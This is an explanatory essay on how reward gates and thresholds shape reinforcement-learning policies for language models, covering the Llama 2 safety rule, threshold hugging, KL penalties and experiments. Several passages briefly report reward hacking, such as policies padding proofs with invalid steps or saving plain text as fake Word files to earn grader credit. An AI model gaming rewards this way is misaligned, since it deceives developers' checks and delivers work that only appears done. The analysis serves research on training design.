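# How Reinforcement-Learning Policies Behave at Hard Reward Thresholds

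## How one reward score switches another on or off

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives the output a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after an earlier stage of training on text, to make a model more helpful, safer or better at mathematics. They usually want several of these improvements at once and have a score for each, but the training procedure needs a single number. The simplest way to get one is to add the scores. Another way is to use a gate, which counts a second score only if the first reaches a cutoff. The reward can then change abruptly at the cutoff, which affects both what the model learns to produce and whether it learns at all.

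### Policies, rewards and advantages

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete response, so the policy assigns a probability to every response the model might write to that prompt. Each response usually receives a single reward. The reward may come from a program, such as one that compares a final answer with the known solution, or from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The reward model outputs a number for any prompt and response.

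A reward model only approximates what people want. If training pursues its scores without restraint, the policy can end up writing responses that score well and read badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then aims to maximise

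$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, and R the reward. The KL divergence compares how likely each response is under the policy and under the reference policy. It is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Lambert notes that many recent setups for training models to reason leave the penalty out.

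The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In one example, a political question has two possible answers. The reference policy gives a slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. With β equal to 1, a reward of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one raises the neutral answer's probability only to about 0.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to about 0.69. The rewards affect these probabilities only through their difference divided by β.

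Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so actual training works from samples. It draws some responses, scores them, and changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\text{average of } A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x),$$

which is an estimate of the policy gradient. The gradient term is the parameter change that would make the sampled response more likely. The factor A, the advantage, is how much better the response scored than some baseline, such as the average reward. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

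Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains an extra network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Four responses with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. If all four have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes some information about the size of the rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pair of responses with rewards 0 and 1 gets the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, as a pair with rewards 0 and 2.

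### Zeroing, overriding and capping

Let s be the gating score, τ the cutoff, r the gated reward, and R the combined reward the policy trains on. The jump is the change in R as s crosses τ. A hard gate applies the whole change at τ, while a soft gate spreads it over a range of values of s.

A zeroing gate removes the gated reward when the gating score falls short:

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } s < \tau.\end{cases}$$

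The jump equals r. Liu and colleagues give the same condition for a combined reward that is a sum, with the gate applied to one term. They recommend it for pairs of rewards that differ greatly in difficulty, because a policy tends to collect the easy reward whatever their weights. In one of their tasks, the model has to answer mathematics problems correctly within a length limit. Suppose correctness and brevity each count 0 or 1 and the developer adds them. A short wrong answer then gets 1, the same as a long correct one. If brevity counts only for correct answers, the short wrong answer gets 0, the long correct answer still gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. In their experiments, models trained with such a condition did better on the objective the developers cared about most than models trained with a larger weight on that objective.

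*H²R* (2026), which also studies mathematical reasoning, uses a gate that sets the process score to zero when the answer is wrong. The process score measures how well structured the reasoning looks, and a policy can raise it by copying the claim it has to prove and padding the steps before it with invalid ones. Without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses had high process scores. Performance was 45.65% with the gate, 41.30% when wrong answers could keep some process credit, and 39.13% with a plain weighted sum. All three percentages are multiples of 1/46, consistent with a test of 46 problems, on which the gate's lead would be only two and three problems. The share of wrong answers with high process scores is therefore stronger evidence for the gate than the difference in performance.

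An overriding gate puts the gating score itself in place of the other reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s \ge \tau,\\ s & \text{if } s < \tau.\end{cases}$$

The jump is r − τ, so its sign depends on the gated reward. Below the cutoff the policy still gains by raising s, whereas a zeroing gate gives every failing response zero. Some developers substitute a fixed number for s. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents (language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to behave safely, scores a finished run against a rubric, a list of written criteria, but gives −0.5 to a run that hits the length limit before it finishes. According to Lambert, developers generally score only finished responses and assign a penalty to the rest, because reward models give unpredictable scores to truncated text.

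Capping stops the credit for s at the cutoff:

$$R = \min(s,\tau) + r.$$

Here R has no jump, though its slope in s falls from one to zero at τ, and r counts on both sides. Capping becomes a true gate when the developer ranks the objectives by priority instead of adding them. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ranks them this way and uses an older method that caps each action's estimated long-run reward, Q, at a threshold, giving min(τ, Q). The driving policy keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the top objective, then chooses among them by the next objective. If two actions both exceed the first threshold, they tie, and the second objective settles the choice. If they fall short by different amounts, the second objective has no influence. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly defines the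 threshold as the value beyond which an objective brings no further benefit.

Wang and colleagues make a theoretical case for a sharp step in the reward. They prove that if the reward must lie between 0 and some bound B, the user's average utility is highest when every response whose utility is below a threshold gets 0 and every response above it gets B. The threshold depends on the prompt, and at the optimum it equals the average utility that the trained policy delivers. The rewards of 0 and 3 in the political example are a step of this kind. The result applies to a step in a single score that doesn't switch a second reward on or off, and it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum in the formula above. Training from samples doesn't reach it, which causes much of the trouble with hard gates.

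### The Llama 2 rule

The best-documented overriding gate comes from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model had difficulty judging both. Each produces a score between 0 and 1. Meta's team combined them as follows, with R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score:

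$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tag marks prompts that might draw unsafe responses. For those prompts, the reward is always the safety score. The gate applies only to the other prompts, where the reward is the helpfulness score if the response is safe enough and the safety score if it is not.

Touvron and colleagues report that the cutoff of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's own safety test set. This means that 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, and that the cutoff caught 55% of the unsafe responses. For every 1,000 unsafe responses, about 550 would fall below 0.15, along with about 70 safe ones. The other 450 or so unsafe responses would be false acceptances, and the policy would receive the helpfulness model's score for each of them.

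The combined score goes through two more steps before training uses it. First, the logit function, log(p/(1−p)), converts the score from a 0-to-1 range to an unbounded scale, mapping 0.5 to zero and stretching differences near 0 and 1. Then whitening shifts and rescales the rewards to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. According to Touvron and colleagues, whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

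If a response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, it is below the cutoff, and its reward before whitening is the logit of 0.14, or −1.82. If the safety score rises to 0.16, the reward becomes the logit of the helpfulness score, so the size of the jump depends entirely on that score.

| Helpfulness score | Reward at safety 0.14 | Reward at safety 0.16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.82 | −2.94 | −1.13 |
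| 0.15 | −1.82 | −1.73 | +0.08 |
| 0.40 | −1.82 | −0.41 | +1.41 |
| 0.70 | −1.82 | +0.85 | +2.66 |
| 0.90 | −1.82 | +2.20 | +4.01 |

For a fairly helpful response, with a helpfulness score of 0.70, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 crosses the cutoff and increases the reward by 2.66. An equal gain just below the cutoff, from 0.12 to 0.14, increases the reward by 0.18. Safety scores above 0.16 don't increase the reward any further.

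In the first row, a barely safe and nearly useless response gets a lower reward than an equally unhelpful response that is slightly less safe, because its helpfulness score replaces a low but higher safety score. At the cutoff, crossing to the safer side lowers the reward of any response with a helpfulness score below 0.15. How often this mattered in Meta's training depends on how many responses had low scores on both models, which can't be determined from the formula. *RUBAS* contains a similar reversal. It subtracts 0.6 from the reward of a finished run whose final response has an empty reasoning trace. If that run's rubric score is below 0.1, its reward falls below the −0.5 given to a run that never finished.

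Whitening changes the size of these jumps but not their direction, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number preserve the order of the rewards. If the standard deviation of the unwhitened rewards were 2, the jump of 2.66 would become 1.33. Even 1.33 is large compared with the KL penalty. Touvron and colleagues set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. With β at 0.01, a gain of one unit in average whitened reward outweighs any increase in KL divergence of less than 100.

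Llama 2 used this design in 2023 for chat models trained with PPO on a single scalar per response. Reward rules have changed a good deal since then, and many gates in recent work use a program or a rubric instead of two learned scores.

### A file-format gate from 2026

One such gate appears in work on office assistants. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built a set of tasks in which an agent has to deliver an actual file, such as a spreadsheet, a Word document or a structured report. A language model plays the user and scores the work against a rubric. Before any scoring takes place, a program checks that the required files exist and have a valid format. The reward is

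$$R = \mathbb{I}[\text{valid deliverable}] \times R_{\text{rubric}},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is a zeroing gate with a gating score that takes only two values.

The check addresses a shortcut in which an agent writes plain text with formatting marks and saves it with a .docx extension, though no word processor would accept the file as a Word document. The simulated user reads the text and gives partial credit for reasonable content. Because a real Word file is harder to produce, a policy in training can drift towards producing fake ones.

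Tan and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, with and without the check. Without it, the training reward collapsed after step 40 and the policy's entropy (the randomness of its outputs) rose sharply. With it, entropy stayed stable and the reward climbed steadily. This supports using the check in practice, but is less clear as evidence of the shortcut. A policy that exploits lenient grading should earn more reward, at least for a while, whereas a collapse in reward with rising entropy is typical of unstable training. The results also come from only one model, one algorithm and one family of tasks.

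Under the Llama 2 rule, a policy's safety score can rise gradually from 0.14 to 0.16 and settle at any value in between, whereas under the format gate a file either opens or doesn't. The two also differ in their errors. Unsafe responses pass the Llama 2 cutoff when the safety model scores them too high, but checking whether a file is valid leaves little room for error. A valid file with poor content passes the format check, but the rubric still applies to it.

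### Gates on each response and constraints on an average

A developer who wants helpful responses subject to a limit on harm has another option, which looks like a gate on paper and works differently. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls the cost c. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the method's objective as

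$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

There is a cutoff here too, but it applies to the average cost over all prompts and responses, so individual responses don't have to meet it.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that a policy can meet a safety limit on average and still give unsafe responses. In their example the limit is zero, so a response is unsafe when its cost is positive. If the policy answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, its average cost is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint even though half of its responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". They call a policy "expected safe" if its average cost is at or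 below zero and "critically safe" if every response meets the limit. Every critically safe policy is also expected safe, but the policy in this example is expected safe without being critically safe.

A zeroing gate scores the same two responses separately. The first keeps its helpfulness reward and the second gets nothing, regardless of the other's score. Under the average constraint, the first response's extra safety offsets the harm in the second. Extra safety doesn't raise the reward under a gate, so the first response would get the same reward if its cost were −0.1.

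Peng and colleagues also tested the difference in training, starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, as expected for a model that already met the constraint. Penalizing each response for its own excess cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. Both methods get their training signal from the learned cost model, so its mistakes affect both.

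Other methods set a limit that falls between constraining the average and constraining each response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists one that replaces the average constraint with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee of safety, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. A gate is in one respect weaker than any of these, because it lowers the reward of a failing response but contains no constraint. A policy can keep producing failing responses if the reference policy assigns them high probability or if training never samples anything better.

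## Why a policy settles just past the cutoff

A hard gate rewards a policy for reaching the cutoff and gives no further reward for exceeding it. If raising the gating score lowers other reward, the policy does best by scoring at the cutoff or slightly above it. Threshold hugging means that a trained policy's outputs cluster in this range. How tightly they should cluster depends on how noisy the gating score is and how strongly the KL penalty discourages moving away from the reference policy.

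### The example without noise

Suppose that passing the gate is worth V = 1 and that each unit of gating score costs c = 0.2 in other reward. A chat model, for instance, might have to leave out useful detail to raise its safety score. The policy starts one unit below the cutoff, at the point where the other reward is highest, so it has no reason to move down. Its payoff from moving up to a score s is

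$$V\cdot \mathbb{I}[s\ge\tau] \;-\; c\,(s-s_0), \qquad s_0=\tau-1.$$

Suppose a policy starts one unit below the cutoff, loses 0.2 for each unit it moves, and gains 1 if it reaches the cutoff. Staying put gives 0. Moving halfway gives −0.1, because the policy incurs the movement penalty without reaching the cutoff. Reaching the cutoff gives 0.8, and going half a unit further gives 0.7. The optimum is therefore exactly the cutoff, provided the gain for reaching it exceeds the penalty for moving there. With these numbers, that is true for any starting point less than five units below.

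The same calculation appears in research on strategic classification, which studies people who alter their data to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) gives a favourable decision a value of 1 and subtracts a penalty proportional to how far an applicant moves. An applicant who can pass with a penalty below 1 moves to the nearest passing point, and the others stay where they are.

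*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example of this effect across a whole population. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, the cutoff is 52, and applicants give up a third of the value of passing for each point they add. Applicants with 50 or 51 move to exactly 52. An applicant with 49 would need three points, which would use up the full value of passing, and so doesn't move. This leaves no one at 50 or 51 and a cluster at 52. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) also finds that only people in a band below the boundary respond to it, and that those who misjudge the boundary may stop short of it or go further than they need to.

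Applicants in these models know the rule and choose their best response in one step. A policy has to find the cutoff through many small updates from sampled rewards, so the calculation gives the optimum but doesn't show whether training reaches it. A policy also produces a spread of scores rather than the single score each applicant has.

### A safety margin against noise

Two responses from the same policy to the same prompt can get different gating scores, and some graders score the same response differently on different occasions. Suppose training controls the average score m, and each response scores m plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let z be the distance from the cutoff to the average, measured in standard deviations, so that m = τ + σz. The policy passes with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its expected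 payoff is

$$W = V\,\Phi(z) - c\,(1+\sigma z).$$

One more unit of average score raises the pass probability by φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of the normal bell curve, and costs c. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, which gives

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{c\,\sigma}{V}.$$

The bell curve is symmetric, so this equation has a positive and a negative solution. The negative one is a local minimum, because raising the score lowers the net reward just below it and increases the net reward just above it. The positive one is the optimum, and σz is the safety margin. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, derive the same condition for applicants whose effort lowers their payoff and whose approver sees only a noisy signal of that effort.

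With σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.1, which gives z = 1.66 and a margin of 0.83. The policy then passes 95% of the time, compared with 50% if its average were exactly at the cutoff. With σ = 0.1, the margin shrinks to 0.24.

| Noise σ | Safety margin | Pass rate | Payoff at that margin | Payoff from staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 99% | 0.744 | 0.000 |
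| 0.5 | 0.83 | 95% | 0.586 | 0.023 |
| 1.0 | 1.18 | 88% | 0.445 | 0.159 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 77% | 0.348 | 0.252 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 62% | 0.304 | 0.299 |
| 2.0 | none | – | – | 0.309 |

As the noise increases, the margin first grows and then shrinks. It is largest, at 1.21, when σ is also 1.21 and z equals 1. Beyond that point, an extra unit of score adds too little certainty to offset c, so the policy does better with a smaller margin. Lowering c widens the margin. At σ = 0.5, for example, halving c to 0.1 increases it from 0.83 to 1.02.

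The bell curve is never higher than 0.399, so the equation has no solution once cσ/V exceeds about 0.4. In the example this happens at σ = 1.99. Beyond that, any increase in the average score lowers the payoff, so the policy does best at its starting point, where about 31% of its responses pass by luck. Si and Zhou call the corresponding choice for an applicant "giving up". Staying at the starting point becomes the better choice at σ of about 1.93, slightly before the other optimum disappears. The starting distance affects this comparison but not the margin. With σ = 0.5, climbing is worthwhile from up to 3.9 units below the cutoff, compared with five units when there is no noise.

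Braverman and Garg reach the same limit from the designer's side, using a model in which the decision-maker can accept each score with some probability between 0 and 1. If that probability never rises faster than the cost of moving, no applicant has a reason to move. In the example, the pass rate would have to rise by less than 0.2 for each unit of score. Normal noise with σ above 1.99 flattens the step enough to meet this condition.

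Training can remove the part of the noise that comes from the policy itself. The table shows that the payoff rises as noise falls, as long as the policy is above the cutoff. A hard gate therefore rewards a policy for making its outputs more uniform as well as for raising their average score. As the outputs become more alike, the best margin should usually shrink. Training doesn't remove noise in the grader, so a policy should keep a wider margin with an erratic grader than with a consistent one. This holds as long as the noise stays below the level at which the margin peaks (1.21 in the example).

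A more precise grader can be worse for the person who sets the cutoff. In Si and Zhou's model, effort helps an applicant pass without making the applicant any better qualified. Less noise makes that effort less risky, which draws in more unqualified applicants, and once precision is high, this harm outweighs the benefit of fewer random errors. The effect disappears if the approver can commit to a standard in advance. Developers are closer to that case because they usually fix the cutoff before training starts, but this protects them only if the cutoff is high enough that getting a bad response past it isn't worth the effort.

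### The optimum under a KL penalty

So far the only cost of a higher gating score has been the loss of other reward. A KL penalty adds a charge for any change in the policy's probabilities, which makes the optimum a whole distribution of scores. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the optimum is the π* introduced earlier, the reference policy reweighted by exp(R/β). Let Z be the sum of the reweighted probabilities, by which each is divided so that they add up to one. Taking the logarithm of π* and substituting it into the definition of the KL divergence turns the training objective into

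$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

If the reward depends on a response only through its gating score, the same rule applies to the scores: the optimal density is the reference density times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one. Under a step reward, every failing score keeps its weight and every passing score has its weight multiplied by exp(V/β). If the reference policy passes with probability A, the optimal policy passes with probability

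$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{V/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{V/\beta}}.$$

Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution, the cutoff is 1.5, V is still 1 and β is one third, so V/β = 3. The reference policy passes 6.7% of the time. The reward multiplies the probability density of passing scores by about 20 before rescaling, which raises the pass rate to 59%.

Training does not otherwise change the distribution of scores among passing responses. Their mean is 1.94 both before and after training, and about two thirds lie within 0.5 of the cutoff in both cases. This clustering comes from the reference policy, because a cutoff of 1.5 lies in the tail of its distribution, where higher scores quickly become rare. At a cutoff of 3, 83% of passing responses would lie within 0.5 of it, compared with only 38% at a cutoff of 0. A histogram showing most passing scores near the cutoff is therefore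 weak evidence that training pushed them there. It is more useful to compare those scores with the reference policy's own passing scores, much as economists who study tax notches compare the incomes clustered near a notch with the distribution they would expect without it.

The distribution of scores below the cutoff also differs from the one in strategic classification, where applicants just short of the cutoff move above it and leave a gap. Under the KL penalty, a response that scores 1.49 loses the same proportion of its probability as one that scores −2, because both get the same reward.

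A policy clusters just past the cutoff more than the reference policy does only if the reward varies above the cutoff. In the running example, the reward is 1 at the cutoff and falls by 0.2 for each unit above it, while failing responses get 0. The density above the cutoff then gains an extra factor of exp(−0.2(s − 1.5)/β), which shifts probability towards the cutoff. The next table compares this case with a flat reward and with one that rises by 0.2 per unit, at two strengths of the KL penalty.

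| Reward above the cutoff | β | Pass rate | Mean passing score | Passes within 0.5 of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1/3 | 59% | 1.94 | 66% |
| Flat | 1/15 | over 99.9% | 1.94 | 66% |
| Falls by 0.2 per unit | 1/3 | 53% | 1.86 | 74% |
| Falls by 0.2 per unit | 1/15 | over 99.9% | 1.70 | 92% |
| Rises by 0.2 per unit | 1/3 | 66% | 2.05 | 56% |
| Rises by 0.2 per unit | 1/15 | over 99.9% | 3.14 | 10% |

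A weaker KL penalty raises the pass rate. If the reward is flat past the cutoff, the distribution of passing scores keeps its shape, but if the reward falls past the cutoff, a weaker penalty also moves those scores closer to it. In that case, as the penalty approaches zero, the scores all converge to the cutoff itself, as in the example without noise.

The KL divergence needed to reach a higher pass rate depends on how often the reference policy already passes. Dymetman shows that reaching 100% would require a divergence of −log A, or 2.71 in the example, compared with 0.95 for reaching 59%. The same gate therefore affects prompts very differently. With V/β = 3, the pass rate rises to 95% on a prompt where the reference policy passes half the time, but to only 2% on one where it passes once in a thousand attempts. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from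 it.

These formulas describe the exact optimum of the penalised objective. GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that with pass-or-fail rewards and a KL penalty, repeated GRPO updates also converge to a pass rate above the reference policy's. That rate may differ from the one given by the formula above.

It is much less certain that the passing responses keep their original proportions. A neural network may be unable to represent the reference policy with its failing responses removed, and Dymetman argues that a weak KL penalty then favours a few responses that reliably pass. His demonstration uses three-token sequences that pass if the first and last tokens match, and a policy that chooses each token based only on the previous one. Nine sequences pass, but at V/β = 5 the trained policy puts 97% of its probability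 on three of them, and at V/β = 10 it puts 97% on one. The demonstration is tiny, and Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction. But V/β can be far higher in practice. For example, it is 133 with the whitened jump of 1.33 and β of 0.01 in the Llama 2 illustration.

If a policy collapses in this way, a flat reward doesn't determine where above the cutoff it ends up. The surviving responses could be ones that barely pass, because the reference policy produces more of those, or high-scoring ones that happen to be easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues note the underlying weakness of a hard step, which is that it gives many different responses exactly the same reward.

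### Limits on an average

When a constraint applies to an average, the best policy can also lie at the boundary, but for a different reason. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that collects both reward and cost over many steps, with later steps counting for less. Let J_r(π) be the policy's expected total reward, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the limit on that cost. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, and allows every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

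The boundary optimality theorem also requires that at least one policy meets the limit, and that any policy that maximises reward without the limit exceeds it. When all its conditions hold, every policy that maximises J_r subject to J_c ≤ d has J_c = d.

The proof works with the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares belongs to some other allowed policy. Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that a policy A is the best one within the limit and has a cost below d. Let B be a policy that maximises reward without the limit, so that its cost is above d. B must earn more than A, because otherwise A would maximise reward without the limit while also meeting it, which the second condition rules out. Now give B's shares a small weight λ and A's the rest. The mixture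 earns more than A, and it stays within the limit as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{d-J_c(A)}{J_c(B)-J_c(A)}.$$

So A wasn't the best policy within the limit. For example, say the limit is 1, A has reward 5 and cost 0.6, and B has reward 10 and cost 3. A mixture that gives B a weight of one sixth has a cost of exactly 1 and a reward of 5.83.

The argument also applies to a language model that gives one response per prompt and is trained with a KL penalty. The penalised objective is concave in the response probabilities, so a mixture of two policies scores at least the weighted average of their scores, and the rest of the proof still holds. By the second condition, the policy hugs the limit if the exponential solution above, computed without the limit, would exceed it.

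The average cost can equal the limit even when no individual response is near it. In a one-response version of the example, the mixture could average 1 while consisting only of responses with costs of 0.6 and 3. A histogram of individual costs would then show no peak at the limit. A gate on each response creates the opposite pattern, in which individual scores cluster near the cutoff and their average lies some distance past it.

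The theorem describes the best of all possible policies, which a neural network may not be able to represent. Fan and colleagues show that the result also holds if the network can match the best constrained reward exactly, but training can still stop at a worse point inside the limit. They also show that a policy inside the limit can gain reward by using a little of its remaining cost allowance if the directions in parameter space that raise reward and cost partly agree, but not if those directions are at right angles or opposed.

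Fan and colleagues' experiment on a simulated navigation task shows that ordinary training doesn't necessarily reach the limit. Two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well inside it, while their own method stayed close to it and earned more reward. Their method reaches the limit by design, because its update raises the cost whenever the policy is below the limit. On a task where the best unconstrained policy already met the limit, the same update would move the policy away from its optimum. The comparison covers only one task, but it shows that a policy well inside a limit isn't necessarily at its optimum.

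### When hugging should not occur

For a zeroing gate without a KL penalty, the position of the optimum depends on h(s), the best gated reward available at each gating score s. The best policy scores where h is highest at or above the cutoff. If h falls from the cutoff onwards, that point is the cutoff itself. If h keeps rising until two units above the cutoff, the best policy scores two units above it, and would do so without any gate. The theorem of Fan and colleagues excludes the same situation for average constraints by requiring that no unconstrained optimum meets the limit.

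Hugging should therefore be weak or absent when the two scores rise together. For instance, a mathematical solution with clearer steps may be both easier to read and more likely to be correct. In the table above, when the reward rises by 0.2 per unit and the KL penalty is weak, only 10% of passing responses are within 0.5 of the cutoff. However, hugging can still occur when the two scores are positively correlated across ordinary responses. Careful responses may beat careless ones on both scores, while the very best responses can improve on one score only by losing some of the other. This trade-off among the best responses matters more as the KL penalty weakens.

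A policy should also stop settling just past the cutoff if raising the gating score further still adds enough reward. If the policy in the running example earned an extra w for each unit of gating score, the net cost of a unit would be 0.2 − w. At w = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the margin widens to 1.02, the same as when the cost is halved. At w above 0.2, every further unit adds net reward, so the score rises until the scale ends, the cost increases or the KL penalty stops it. Under the Llama 2 rule, the reward on prompts with a safety tag is always the safety score, so the policy has no incentive to stop at 0.15. On other prompts, the safety score earns nothing above 0.15, so a policy would settle near that value wherever more safety meant less helpfulness.

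Rewarding scores above the cutoff can be useful in itself. Wang and colleagues compared a capped reward with an uncapped one in two methods that steer a fixed model as it writes. With the cap, the average score on the original reward fell from 3.10 to 2.96 in one method and rose slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29, in the other. They attribute the harm to the cap removing distinctions among the better responses, but the results are too mixed to show how large that harm is.

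An overriding gate can also make a policy settle just below the cutoff. If the best gated reward the policy can reach is lower than τ, the combined reward is highest just below the cutoff, where the policy still receives the gating score. Under the Llama 2 rule, a policy that could score no higher than 0.05 on helpfulness for some prompt would earn the most with a safety score just below 0.15, so it would be rewarded for giving responses the gate was meant to discourage.

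## What experiments show about policies near a cutoff

The most direct way to test whether a cutoff shapes a policy is to train the same model with two cutoffs and compare the outputs. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* with a model that draws a box around an object in a photograph.

### Two cutoffs in an image task

The score in this task is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It ranges from 0 for a box that misses the object to 1 for a perfect box. A box of the right size and shape scores 0.5 if it is off to one side by a third of its width, 0.75 if it is off by a seventh, and 0.9 if it is off by a nineteenth.

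Two of the policies received a reward of 1 if a box's IoU exceeded a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The cutoff was 0.5 for one policy and 0.75 for the other. A third policy's reward was the IoU itself. All three used the same pretrained image network, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and trained for 30 passes through the training images. Each policy had four outputs, each of which chose one of 50 values for a box coordinate. Ramasubramanian and colleagues then took each policy's most likely box for images it had not seen in training, and measured the share of images on which that box exceeded three standards.

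| Training reward | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 | IoU above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if IoU is above 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 if IoU is above 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| IoU itself | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each policy did as well as the others up to its own cutoff and worse beyond it. Of the boxes that passed the 0.5 cutoff, about 62% had an IoU below 0.75 when the policy had trained on that cutoff, compared with about 19% when it had trained on the continuous reward. Of the boxes that passed the 0.75 cutoff, about 62% had an IoU below 0.9 when the policy had trained on that cutoff, compared with about 38% under the continuous reward. Sampling more boxes per image during training, up to 1,024, did not eliminate these differences.

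The policies differed in their training objective as well as their reward. For the two cutoffs, Ramasubramanian and colleagues used MaxRL, a method that maximises the logarithm of the probability of success. For the continuous reward they used their own method, TailRL, which maximises

$$\int_0^1 \log \Pr(\text{reward} > t)\,dt,$$

the average of that logarithm over every possible cutoff t. If the reward is only ever 0 or 1, exceeding any t between them means the same thing, so TailRL becomes identical to MaxRL. The three runs can therefore count as one method with three rewards. But TailRL gives extra weight to rare, high rewards, and a continuous reward might have done less well without it. In the same image task, TailRL with 16 sampled boxes per image beat both GRPO and RLOO (a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation) with 1,024, although all of them received the continuous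 IoU. The comparison between the two cutoffs avoids this problem, because both policies had the same objective. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 more than doubled the share of boxes above 0.75 and increased the share above 0.9 about twelvefold.

The result is evidence that a policy stops improving past the cutoff, which is weaker than evidence that the cutoff pulls scores towards it. A more accurate box carries no penalty in this task, so the reward is flat above the cutoff. This corresponds to c = 0 in the running example, where a higher average score always helps by making an accidental failure less likely, but the benefit soon becomes negligible. With normal noise, a small increase in the average score adds only about 1% as much to the pass rate when the average is three standard deviations above the cutoff as when it is at the cutoff. A policy can therefore stay at a mediocre IoU because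 improving it would barely increase the expected reward.

### A correctness gate on faster programs

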